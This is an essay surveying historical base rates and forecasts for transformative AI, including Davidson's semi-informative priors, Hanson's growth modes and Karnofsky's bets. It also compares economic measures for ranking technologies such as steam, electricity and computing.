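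Doubling 15% to get 30% also mixes two starting points. A count that starts in 1500 includes only the industrial revolution, so the estimate should be about 20% using Alexander's GDP figure or 15% using his productivity figure. A count that starts two million years ago also includes the farming revolution, but each revolution then has only a 10% chance of falling within the lifetime, so the total is again about 20%. This evidence therefore probably supports an estimate of 20% better than one of 30%, though 20% is still about 600 times deBoer's 0.033%.

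The larger difficulty is that the 15% is a share of past progress, not a probability about the future. It measures how likely the greatest advance so far is to fall within this lifetime, given that it happened at some point in the past. To turn it into a forecast, we must assume that the next 40 years will contain about as many doublings as the last 40, and that revolutions will keep arriving at the same average rate per doubling. That rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two revolutions. If revolutions arrive at random, the 90% confidence interval for the true average number over the same stretch of history runs from about 0.4 to 6.3, so the chance of another within 40 years could be anything from 4% to 48%.

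The revolutions also caused some of the growth. The last 40 years contain many doublings because the Industrial Revolution had already happened, so we can't treat those doublings simply as chances for a revolution.

When we count by progress, the slowdown deBoer describes does lower the chance, because slower growth means fewer doublings in a lifetime. But it doesn't bring the chance back down to his 0.033%, because growth has still been faster in his lifetime than it was before. A tripling over deBoer's life means growth of 2.5% to 3% a year, while HumanProgress puts growth at 0.3% a year between 1500 and 1820 and at 1.3% in the period that followed.

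Alexander is less sure about catastrophe. If the world ended tomorrow, 7% of all humans would have been alive for it, but he says he doesn't know how to turn this into the chance of that happening. He also thinks evidence can easily overturn any such prior. For example, the prior chance of being born in Los Angeles is 0.05%, but it no longer applies to someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward.

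### Growth modes

Hanson used his data to ask whether the economy might speed up again as it did with farming and industry. He described history as a series of growth modes, each with its own steady rate. In the model he prefers, output doubled about every 224,000 years when people hunted and foraged, and every 909 years when they farmed. The industrial mode has a doubling time of 6.3 years. World output has not grown that fast, because in this model the farming and industrial modes were still blending in 2000.

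On this view, an economy always contains some processes that grow faster than the whole. Nearly all slow down when they reach limits set by the rest of the economy. Very occasionally, one changes the economy so deeply that everything else speeds up to match it. Such a change may be possible only once the economy is large or dense enough, which would explain why nobody industrialised in 5000 BC.

Hanson combined the output of an old mode, *x*, and a new one, *y*, with the formula (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. If *a* is very large, the total is close to the output of the larger mode, so the economy switches suddenly. If *a* is close to zero, the change is slow. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Farming replaced hunting fairly abruptly because both needed the same land and labour.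 The later transition was gradual because industry and farming complemented each other.

The world economy has grown more than a hundred times faster in each successive mode, from hunting to farming to industry. If the next jump is similar in size, the economy will double every one to three weeks. Hanson estimated the timing by assuming that a mode lasts for a certain number of doublings. Hunting lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, while industry had gone through 9.2 by 2000. By this rule, a new mode should have appeared in 1976 or 1996.

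It didn't, and a slightly different model gives different dates. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponential curves, which splits the industrial era in two, and got possible dates of 1963, 2032 and 2066. The two models had average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, so the data hardly distinguish between a transition that is overdue and one that is decades away. The forecast speed has also changed. In June 1998, Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* suggested a doubling time of between one month and four years. In the December 2000 version of his paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

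The ancient data are poor because nobody recorded Stone Age output. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, instead combined estimates of population and income per person. Hanson explains that De Long inferred early incomes from population growth rates. For most of the series, "world output" is therefore based largely on population. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures with genetic estimates, such as 10,000 people in two million BC.

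De Long said his choice of population authority hardly mattered because nearly all of them agreed, though one estimate for about 5000 BC was eight times higher than the rest. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authorities often copy one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) found only two serious attempts to estimate long-run world growth, De Long's and Maddison's. Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 population atlas by McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500, and Hanson traces De Long's figures, as far back as 10,000 BC, to the same atlas. De Long introduced a reprint of his paper, Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), by saying it was time to update it.

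Karnofsky explains in *A note on historical economic growth* that the much faster growth since the Industrial Revolution could reflect either a new mode or continuous acceleration. David Roodman fitted a continuously accelerating curve for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and extending it leads to explosive growth some time between 2043 and 2065. He warned that his model doesn't properly fit a change as sudden as the Industrial Revolution, and that readers should take the projection loosely. An earlier curve of this kind, published in 1960, predicted an infinite human population in the early twenty-first century.

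Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* points out that growth has risen greatly over history and that nobody is certain why. People who don't trust any particular model should therefore give some probability to another rise. This modest conclusion is the easiest to defend. Two transitions are enough reason to take the possibility seriously, but not enough to predict when it would happen, let alone that the economy would double in weeks.

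### Seventy years of trying

Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked the narrower question of how likely AGI by a given date should seem to someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. This person learns only how much effort people put into the research each year and whether they have succeeded. Davidson defined AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost.

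The starting point is Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of another sunrise when all you know is that the sun has risen every day so far. The rule adds two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and uses the share of days with a sunrise as the estimate. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4 in 5.

For AGI, this rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. These chances are absurdly high for an ambitious research project, so Davidson replaced the 50% with a smaller first-year chance, *p*. If *p* is 1/100, the forecaster starts as if there had already been one success in 100 tries. Each year without AGI adds a failure, so after *n* years the chance of success in the following year is one in *n* + 1/*p*.

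To get the chance over several years, it is easier to calculate the chance of failing every time. After 70 failures with *p* = 1/100, the chance of failing next year is 169/170, then 170/171 the year after, and so on. When we multiply these fractions, each numerator cancels the denominator before it. Over ten years only 169/179 is left, so the chance of success is 10/179, or 5.6%. In general, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

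*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

With *p* = 1/300 the result is 2.6%. Seventy years without AGI lower the yearly chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 170, or from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, which is a smaller drop than people often assume. Someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely in the next decade must have thought from the beginning that it would take centuries.

The formula also can't give AGI more than a 10/80, or 12.5%, chance of arriving in the ten years after 2026, however large *p* is. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance within ten years therefore needs specific evidence about AI, a later starting date, or a measure of effort other than years.

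Davidson used four reference classes to choose *p*. The last column of the table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance within ten years, after 70 years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
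| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Below 5.6%, perhaps below 2.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

He considered the ambitious technologies the most relevant. His 11 examples took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded, which he tried to correct for in the cautious estimate. The mathematical conjectures have the best data but resemble AGI the least. He called all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure.

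The limit of 1/130 a year is based on two past transformations and the assumption that the chance of another rises and falls with technical progress. At that rate, there is a 27% chance of another transformation within 40 years. This is close to Alexander's 30%, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both men counted two revolutions and tied the chance of another to technical progress. Davidson treats the figure as an upper limit for AGI, since the next transformation might be something else, and adds that history may contain no development as large as AGI.

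Davidson also measured effort in two ways other than years. One counted each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as a try, and the other counted each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both quantities have grown quickly, so the coming years contain an unusually large share of the tries. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research and 15% when he counted computing power.

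Combining these, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other choices he found plausible gave 1% to 18% for 2036. At the low end, *p* is 1/1000 and computing power gets no weight. At the high end, *p* is 1/100 and the count most likely starts in 2000, about when computers as powerful as the brain first became affordable.

Some of Davidson's inputs are already dated. In the more cautious of his two scenarios, the computing power used for the largest system grows about 2,200-fold between 2020 and 2036. Sarma and colleagues' lower figure is fourfold growth a year, which would produce the same increase in less than six years. If that rate is right, much of the effort Davidson expected by 2036 has already happened without producing AGI by his definition. An updated calculation would have to count those additional failed attempts,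 as well as the additional attempts that continued growth would bring.

The chance of AGI by 2036 depends on when the count of years begins. With *p* at 1/100, a start in 1956 gives 8.9%. A sceptic might start in 5000 BC instead, because people have been trying to automate their work since then. Counting every year from that date cuts the chance to about 0.2%, but this repeats deBoer's assumption that an ancient year counts as much as a modern one. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technical progress, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted for only 139 to 220 modern ones, and the chance was 4% to 5%.

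A reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the model useless because no event in AI research counts as a "first trial" with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials needn't be real events. He says they are a convenient way to assign probabilities to different amounts of effort AGI might take, and that the choice of inputs matters more than the use of trials.

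A commenter on the EA Forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* raised an objection that is harder to dismiss: the same prior should also apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality or the defeat of ageing. If each gets a sizeable probability, the expected number of breakthroughs may become implausibly high. Davidson had considered this problem, which is why he included a class of technologies under development in 2020. He assumed that researchers were working on ten transformative technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in a decade, but he had very little confidence in the exact limit.

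The model also leaves out how good AI systems are. Davidson wrote in 2021 that this made its near-term predictions too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Systems have improved so much since then that the omission may now make the predictions too low.

### How much proof should a forecast need?

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's figures to answer people who find predictions of transformative AI too wild to take seriously. He thought this reaction usually relies on an unstated base rate. For instance, we doubt a founder who promises to build the next Google because there may be millions of start-ups and almost none of them become Google.

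He gave transformative AI, meaning AI that could automate nearly all the work behind scientific and technological progress, more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. He judged these figures to be not much higher than Davidson's 8% and 13%, and concluded that the burden of proof isn't enormous. Moving from 8% to 10% does take very little evidence, but moving from 13% to 50% takes evidence about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by 2060 as if it isn't.

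Karnofsky's claim that this may be the most important century is harder to support. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries to choose from. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions. Karnofsky replied that a very long future would put us near its beginning, where the decisive events are more likely to happen. He thought humanity could plausibly settle the galaxy in the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each of them about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the crucial one.

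That is still far from the 15% to 30% he believed. To get from 1 in 1,000 to 15%, he needs evidence that is about 180 times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. To get to 30%, it must be about 430 times as likely. He offered some evidence that doesn't depend on the details of AI. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. These facts show that the present is unusual, but not that the decisive change comes in this century rather than in one of the next ten.

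AI forecasts also resemble the many failed predictions of a new world, which taw had in mind on LessWrong. Karnofsky describes a similar class of people who claim that their own cause has global or even galactic stakes. He says most of them must be wrong, so readers should ask whether the case for AI has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it. This is fair advice, but people who believed failed prophecies presumably also thought they had better arguments or more trustworthy people on their side.

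His other reply is that some people presumably will live in the most important century, so we should distrust any habit of thought that would reliably lead them to deny it. This is a good reason not to dismiss the claim regardless of the evidence, but it isn't a reason to avoid starting from a low probability, because evidence can still persuade someone who starts at 1 in 1,000.

Failed prophecies are hard to count. If a thousand people expect the same apocalypse in the same year, that is closer to one failure than to a thousand. The record of failures is also evidence about prophets rather than about how often the world changes. Suppose a transformation has a 20% chance of arriving in any 40-year period, and somebody predicts one in every period regardless. The prediction is then no evidence either way, and the estimate should stay at 20%. Taw's class of failed prophecies is a good reason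 to ignore confidence and enthusiasm, including that of AI researchers, who were too optimistic in the 1950s and 1960s, but it is not a reason to estimate a probability below the base rate for the event itself.

DeBoer criticized Harari partly for making predictions too vague to be proved wrong. In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the American economy would stay "normal" for three years. *zeshen's shortform* lists the conditions that must all hold on 14 February 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, real GDP must be no more than 35% above its February 2026 level, and no occupational category may have lost half its jobs. In late February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning under those terms.

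Alexander's forecasts are now well above his historical prior. *My AI Opinions* (Alexander, June 2026) gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Davidson's formula with *p* = 1/100 gives 4.5% for the eight years to 2034, although for a more demanding kind of AI. If the definitions were the same, moving from 4.5% to 50% would require evidence about 21 times as likely if AI reaches that level by 2034 as if it doesn't. Alexander's evidence is what AI systems can already do.

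Karnofsky made a longer bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise pays $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if his chance of winning is 1 in 6. He believes his side would have lost in every previous 20-year period, including during the Industrial Revolution, when the world economy grew about 1.3% a year. Quadrupling in 20 years would take growth of 7.2% a year.

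## How technologies are ranked by importance

Base rates for big changes, such as those of Alexander and Davidson, depend on which changes someone counts as big. The claim that AI is the biggest technological change in history also depends on how changes are ranked. The statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by judgement, on a scale modelled on the one for earthquakes. Economists use prices and output, and on some of their measures the steam engine ranks well below the computer.

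### The Technological Richter Scale

Silver introduced the Technological Richter Scale in his book *On the Edge*. *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes it in full. Level 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower. An invention reaches level 4 when somebody pays for it and level 5 when it matters within its own category, like Cool Ranch Doritos. Claims about AI concern the upper half of the scale.

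| Level | Silver's description | His examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Disrupts its own field, with some effects beyond it; on the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), microwave ovens, the video cassette recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7), blockchain |
| 8 | Disrupts the whole of society; a candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
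| 9 | Changes the course of human history beyond dispute | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Begins a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humanity's dominant position; other forms of "technological singularity" |

Silver modeled his scale on the one used for earthquakes. Inventions at each level have ten times the impact of those one level below and are about a tenth as common.

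If a 6 arrives about once a year, a 7 should arrive once a decade, an 8 once a century, a 9 once in a thousand years and a 10 once in ten thousand. The past 12,000 years would then contain about a dozen 9s, which roughly fits Silver's remark that you can count them on one or two hands. The dates fit less well, because printing and nuclear weapons arrived within 500 years of each other, and electric power, cars and the internet all spread within about 120 years. We would expect this clustering if we counted by progress instead of years, as Alexander argues we should.

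Together, the rules also imply that every level contributes the same total impact, so a century's ten 7s have as much impact as its single 8. With real earthquakes, however, one step in magnitude means ten times the shaking but about 32 times the energy, so the rare large ones release most of the energy. If technological impact behaves like energy, a single 10 has more impact than everything below it combined. Silver gives no evidence for choosing between these two patterns.

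### Disputed placements

Silver put blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Blockchain lost so badly in thezvi's poll comparing it with various 6s that he moved it to a low 6 at best. He also cited an estimate by Claude that microwaves have saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, compared with a market value of about $2 trillion for all cryptocurrency. The first figure is a language model's guess at the past benefit to users, while the second is what investors will pay for an asset, including their hopes for it. A technology can have enormous benefits and no market value, as the wheel does.

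Microwaves then lost heavily to the 7s. Credit cards were a plausible 8 in thezvi's view, at least with debit cards included. Electricity easily beat cars and the internet, although Silver rates all three as 8s. This is consistent with the scale, since an 8.9 has almost eight times the impact of an 8.0, but it does suggest that people find it easier to say which of two technologies matters more than how many times more.

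Some of the multiples are hard to believe. Electricity, between 8 and 9 on the scale, would have 100 to 1,000 times the impact of the Post-it note, but most people would surely put the ratio far higher. thezvi mentions a concern that the lower levels take up too much of the scale and should be compressed to make room at the top.

Silver's rating of farming raises a similar problem. He explains level 10 with the Holocene, the geological epoch of roughly the past 12,000 years, in which humans became the dominant species and began to reshape the Earth with their technologies. Farming was presumably the most important of those technologies, yet he rates it a 9 and names no past invention as a 10. On his ratings, AI that started a new epoch would be the biggest technological change in history, but it would only equal farming if farming were also a 10.

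Silver calls nuclear weapons "something of an odd case". They have little effect on daily life in a country under a nuclear umbrella, but he ranks them at 9 because, in expected-value terms, they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. On a scale where each level is worth ten times the one below, a 10% chance of a 10 counts for as much as a certain 9, and a 1% chance counts for as much as a certain 8. So anyone who gives AI even a 1% chance of becoming a 10 should already rank it with electricity, even if today's models have had little effect. The wheel is a 9 because of what it has already done, so the list ranks some technologies by their past effects and others by what they might do.

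When GPT-4 was the current generation, thezvi thought AI would eventually reach 8.0 on the scale even if models never improved, and about 8.5 with the improvements he was very confident of. He expected any substantial advance beyond that to lead to a 10, because he found it hard to imagine AI stopping at 9. Expert panels have since placed AI on the scale too. But the scale has no unit, so people who agree on every fact about AI can still rate it differently.

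### General-purpose technologies

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed three criteria for a general-purpose technology. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving, and makes further inventions possible in the sectors that use it. Electric motors met the third criterion by letting manufacturers redesign their factories, and these redesigns were worth much more than the energy the motors saved.

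*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) quotes a longer definition by Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw. The technology must start with a lot of room for improvement, become widely used, have many different uses, and have many complementarities with other technologies. Wide use and many uses are separate conditions, since light bulbs are widely used but do only one job. A complementarity exists, for example, when cheaper power leads firms to buy more machines, or when a new power source is fully useful only after engineers redesign the machines. In a later book, the three economists listed 24 such technologies, beginning with the domestication of plants.

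These definitions sort technologies without ranking them. They also exclude some that Silver places near the top, such as nuclear weapons, which have very few uses. And they don't define what counts as one technology. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), part of an American government report on science, lists semiconductors, digital technology and the internet separately. It also includes the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering, neither of which is a device.

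AI probably qualifies as a general-purpose technology. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) argues that it is likely to be a distinct one because it offers new ways of producing things in many fields. In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021) think economists were too quick to apply the label. They propose calling AI a "large technical system", historians' term for networks of interlocking parts such as the electricity grid.

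Being a general-purpose technology would put AI in a group with two dozen others. To be the biggest technological change, it would have to belong to a higher category. In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) considers one such category when he asks whether AI could also be a "revolutionary" technology. He argues that if AI ultimately replaces human labour in most domains, the closest parallels are the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Meeting that condition depends on how people use AI as well as what it can do.

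### What railways saved

The economic historian Robert Fogel wanted to know how much poorer the United States would have been in 1890 without railways. His answer, published in 1964, used a measure called social savings, which compares the cost of a new technology with the cost of the next best alternative. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, gives the formula as

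social saving = (*P*₀ − *P*₁) × *T*₁,

where *P*₀ is the price of moving a tonne of freight by water, *P*₁ is the price by rail, and *T*₁ is the amount that went by rail. Suppose a railway carries 100 tonnes at £1 each and a canal would have charged £4. The social saving is £300.

This is too high, because people would have sent less at £4 a tonne. Studies suggest that the elasticity of demand was about −0.5, meaning that a 1% rise in price cut the quantity by about 0.5%. In the example, shippers would have sent only 50 tonnes by canal, and the true gain from the railway is £200. Fogel knew this and wanted an upper limit. Crafts suggests halving such estimates as a rule of thumb, but under his own formula halving is right only if the alternative cost nine times as much as rail. The correction is small when canals were nearly as cheap as railways.

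Fogel's upper limit for freight was 4.7% of American national product. He concluded that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century" (quoted in Crafts, 2003, *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras*). Albert Fishlow, who also studied American railways, thought the calculation was flawed and that the true figure was at least 10%.

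Elsewhere, estimates of the social savings from rail freight range from 4.6% in Russia in 1907 to 10.2% in England and Wales in 1890, 26% in Argentina in 1913 and 31.5% in Mexico in 1910. The savings were largest where the alternative was a road. Britain already had canals and coastal shipping, and as late as 1910 ships carried almost 60% of its domestic freight, measured in ton-miles. So social savings depend as much on a country's alternatives as on the train. The estimates also depend on old price data. One estimate for Spain in 1912 was 18.5%, but later research found that road transport had been cheaper than people thought and reduced it to 7%.

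The steam engine itself scores even lower. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, cites Nick von Tunzelmann's estimate that without James Watt's improved engine, British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower. Mills could use water wheels, and mines already had older steam engines. Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker estimated that information and communications technology (computers, software and telecoms equipment) saved the United States 5.6% of GDP between 1985 and 2001. That is more than Fogel's figure for railways but less than Fishlow's. Bayoumi and Haacker's figure is not an upper limit, because they estimated how demand responds to price.

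### How much growth came from each technology

Unlike social savings, which economists estimate by imagining a world without the invention, growth accounting divides up the growth that actually happened. To estimate a technology's contribution, economists multiply the growth rate of the capital invested in it by the share of national income that this capital earns, then add the efficiency gains in the industry concerned, multiplied by that industry's share of output.

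Famous technologies can look small because they earn a small share of national income. Between 1830 and 1860, the steam power installed in Britain grew by 6.3% a year, but steam engines earned only 0.7% of national income, so the investment added 0.04 percentage points a year to growth. American computer hardware earned only 1% of income between 1974 and 1990, but its stock grew by 28.8% a year, so it added 0.29 points a year.

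For steam as a whole, including railways, Crafts calculated these contributions to the growth of British output per worker:

| Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.21 |

Steam contributed almost nothing during the years most people associate with the Industrial Revolution. In 1830 steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock and supplied no more power than water did. The yearly cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire mill was £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830. It fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910, as engineers learned to use high-pressure steam.

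By the same method, electricity contributed 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth between 1899 and 1929, and 0.98 in the 1920s. Information technology contributed 0.69 points a year between 1974 and 1990, and 1.86 between 1996 and 2000. Adding up the yearly figures, steam raised British output per worker by about 21 points in 150 years, while information technology added about 25 points to American growth in 27 years.

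The comparison with electricity is less secure. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points in the 1920s came from spillovers, which are efficiency gains outside the electrical industry. The economic historians Paul David and Gavin Wright found that productivity had sped up most in the industries that adopted electric motors fastest, and Crafts used their result to estimate the gain from better factory layouts. His figures for information technology include no spillovers, because nobody had measured them. Without spillovers, electricity contributed only about 0.3 points in the 1920s. However, the figures also favor computers in one respect, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality but made no such adjustment for steam or electricity. Crafts thinks this added nearly 0.2 points to the figure for computers. Without that adjustment, computers' contribution before 1995 would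 be similar to electricity's between 1899 and 1929.

Growth accounting can also credit a producing country with gains that go to its foreign customers. Between 1996 and 2000, producing information technology added 6.71 points a year to Singapore's output, but falling prices for it added only 0.30 points a year to domestic demand. Singapore exported most of what it made, so foreign customers got much of the benefit. Crafts reports the same pattern for British cotton. Its growth during the Industrial Revolution was worth 25% of national income in 1841 when measured by output, but about 11% after allowing for the falling price of British exports.

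### What people would pay

Neither method works well for things that nobody could buy before. A railway passenger could travel at a speed no coach had reached, so comparing fares leaves out most of the benefit. Consumer surplus is the difference between what people are willing to pay for something and what they actually pay. The economic historian Tim Leunig calls it the best definition of a new technology's value to welfare.

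Jerry Hausman estimated that mobile phones gave Americans $111 billion of consumer surplus (value beyond what they paid) in 1999, or a little over 1% of GDP. In earlier work he approximated consumer surplus as half of current revenue divided by the price elasticity of demand, ignoring the minus sign. By this formula, a service with $10 billion of sales produces a surplus of $10 billion if the elasticity is 0.5 and $50 billion if it is 0.1.

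Technologies that people can't do without therefore score highest, which brings fire and farming back to the top. But the surplus from a necessity has no clear limit, since a starving person would give everything for food. The shortcut of estimating surplus as half of revenue also fails for anything free, because it puts the surplus at zero.

The table sets the measures side by side. Crafts's figures end before modern AI, so most of the last column is blank.

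| Measure | Steam | Electricity | Computing | AI to date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver's scale | | 8 | 8 (the internet) | |
| General-purpose technology? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably (Kishtainy); disputed by Vannuccini and Prytkova |
| Social savings | Up to 1.8% of GDP for engines in Britain; 4.7% of national product for US rail freight, 1890 | | 5.6% of US GDP, 1985–2001 | |
| Highest contribution to growth, in points a year | 0.38 (Britain, 1850–70) | 0.98 (US, 1919–29, with spillovers) | 1.86 (US, 1996–2000) | "Modest" (Kishtainy, no figure) |
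| Consumer surplus | | | $111 billion (US mobile phones, 1999) | |

Computing ranks above steam on growth figures alone, but many historians would object that industrialisation mattered because of what it started. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, agrees that the essence of industrialisation was "the invention of a new method of invention", not rapid growth at the time. Growth accounting attributes the growth from each later invention to that invention, and none of it to the method. Kishtainy thinks that AI is also a new method of invention. If he is right, growth accounting will miss much of AI's importance too.

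### One technology or several?

*Artificial intelligence and productivity* (Corrado, Haskel and Jona-Lasinio, 2021) treats AI as a combination of software, hardware and databases. On that view, spending on AI counts as spending on computing, and anyone who wants a separate total for AI has to subtract it from the total for computing.

How broadly a technology is defined can change the result a great deal. Stationary steam engines never contributed more than 0.14 percentage points a year to British growth, but including railways raises steam's contribution to 0.38. Counting only hardware, and not software or communications equipment, lowers computing's contribution in the late 1990s from 1.86 points to 1.15. On Silver's scale, five technologies rated 8.0 become a single 8.7 when grouped as one, and ten become a 9.

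The top entries in most rankings are broad groups of technologies. "Agriculture" covers wheat, rice, cattle, ploughs and irrigation, which people developed over thousands of years. A fair comparison might be computing as a whole, including AI. Language models alone seem more comparable to a single technology within agriculture, such as the plough. Someone who calls AI the biggest technological change in history may be describing a change that began with the first electronic computers.

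It is also unclear how to credit a technology that depends on another. Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that comparing AI with electricity is tricky because AI runs on electricity. If a data centre needs both power and chips to produce output worth £100 million a year, losing either one would eliminate the whole £100 million. Giving each full credit would therefore attribute £200 million to an output of £100 million. And if a technology gets credit for everything built on it, the earliest technology always ranks highest, so AI can never overtake electricity and electricity can never overtake metalworking.

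Garfinkel avoids double counting by comparing contributions over fixed periods. He imagines asking an economist in 2100 whether AI contributed at least as much to American productivity growth between 2010 and 2100 as electricity did between 1900 and 1940. He guessed a 50% to 75% chance that the economist would say yes, though he had no very principled reason for the number. But AI's period is 90 years long and electricity's is only 40. At 0.56 points a year, electricity would have added about 22 points in total. If the economist compares totals, AI needs only about 0.25 points a year to match electricity, which is less than steam contributed at its peak. If she compares yearly rates, AI needs more than twice as much.

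### So far, or in the end?

People who call AI the biggest change in history are usually making a prediction. Kishtainy describes AI's contribution to productivity so far as modest, and steam's was also modest for a long time. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, dates steam's greatest impact to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. An economist using Crafts's methods in 1830 would have ranked steam among the minor inventions.

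So a small effect today tells us little about AI's eventual rank. But that rank is itself a forecast, and it can't be evidence that the forecast is right. Also, we remember steam because it succeeded. Historians list great inventions afterwards, when the disappointments have been forgotten. Most inventions that had contributed 0.01 points a year after several decades were probably not about to transform the world. The argument over blockchain suggests how unreliable such lists would be if people wrote them at the time.

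Alexander's choice between absolute and proportional growth also affects rankings. Absolute amounts favour later technologies, and even percentage points do if overall growth has sped up. Steam contributed 0.26 percentage points a year to growth in Britain between 1830 and 1860, while information technology contributed 2.7 times as much, 0.69 points, in the United States between 1974 and 1990. But Crafts also gives these contributions as shares of all growth in output per person, which are 24% for steam and 30% for information technology. By that measure, steam was almost as important to Britain's economy in its period as information technology was to the American economy in its own.

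The economists' measures leave out most harm. National accounts include the cost of building a nuclear weapon as output and deduct nothing for the risk that somebody will use it. Silver's scale does include harm, but adds it to benefit instead of subtracting it, so a technology that cures every disease and one that kills everybody could both be a 10. That makes the scale suitable for judging whether AI would be the biggest technological change, but a poor way to decide whether to welcome it.

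### Several comparisons at once

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI's risks with those of nuclear technology, its effects on work and productivity with those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread with that of computing over the past fifty years. Makrehchi proposes using these separate comparisons instead of searching for a single best one.

Makrehchi draws different expectations from each comparison. Like nuclear technology, AI has both peaceful and military uses, and some failures could be irreversible. But a bomb needs rare materials and large facilities, while anyone can copy a model cheaply once its developer has released it, so he thinks treaties like those for arms control may be too slow. The comparison with industrialisation leads him to expect long-run growth with painful shocks along the way. Based on personal computers, the internet and mobile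 phones, he expects many people to use AI and a few companies to produce the most advanced systems.

Makrehchi's approach is more useful for planning than a ranking, because a government can prepare for accidents and for job losses at the same time. It also avoids arguments in which each side picks the reference class that suits it. But it doesn't show how big a change AI will be, because the internet and the Industrial Revolution were changes of very different sizes and Makrehchi gives no weights for combining them.

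He argues that history contains no true singularity, meaning a break so sharp that existing institutions could not cope. His examples are writing, the printing press, the Black Death, the exchange of crops and diseases after Columbus, industrialisation, nuclear weapons and the internet, all of which he says societies eventually absorbed. But the list leaves out farming, and a society that failed to absorb a change may not have survived to be an example. The word "absorbed" also understates the harm done to societies in the Americas after 1492.

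Makrehchi suggests five tests of whether AI is still following the pattern of earlier technologies. Two are whether simple models can still predict AI systems' performance from the resources that go into them, and whether those systems have begun to improve themselves without human oversight. The others are whether audits still reduce harm, whether computing power, energy and data still limit progress, and whether labour markets, schools and the law can adapt within years. Forecasters can check these tests before AI's final rank is known. The prediction test is probably the weakest, because a predictable trend could still carry AI past human ability in most fields.

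## Extrapolating measured trends in model capability

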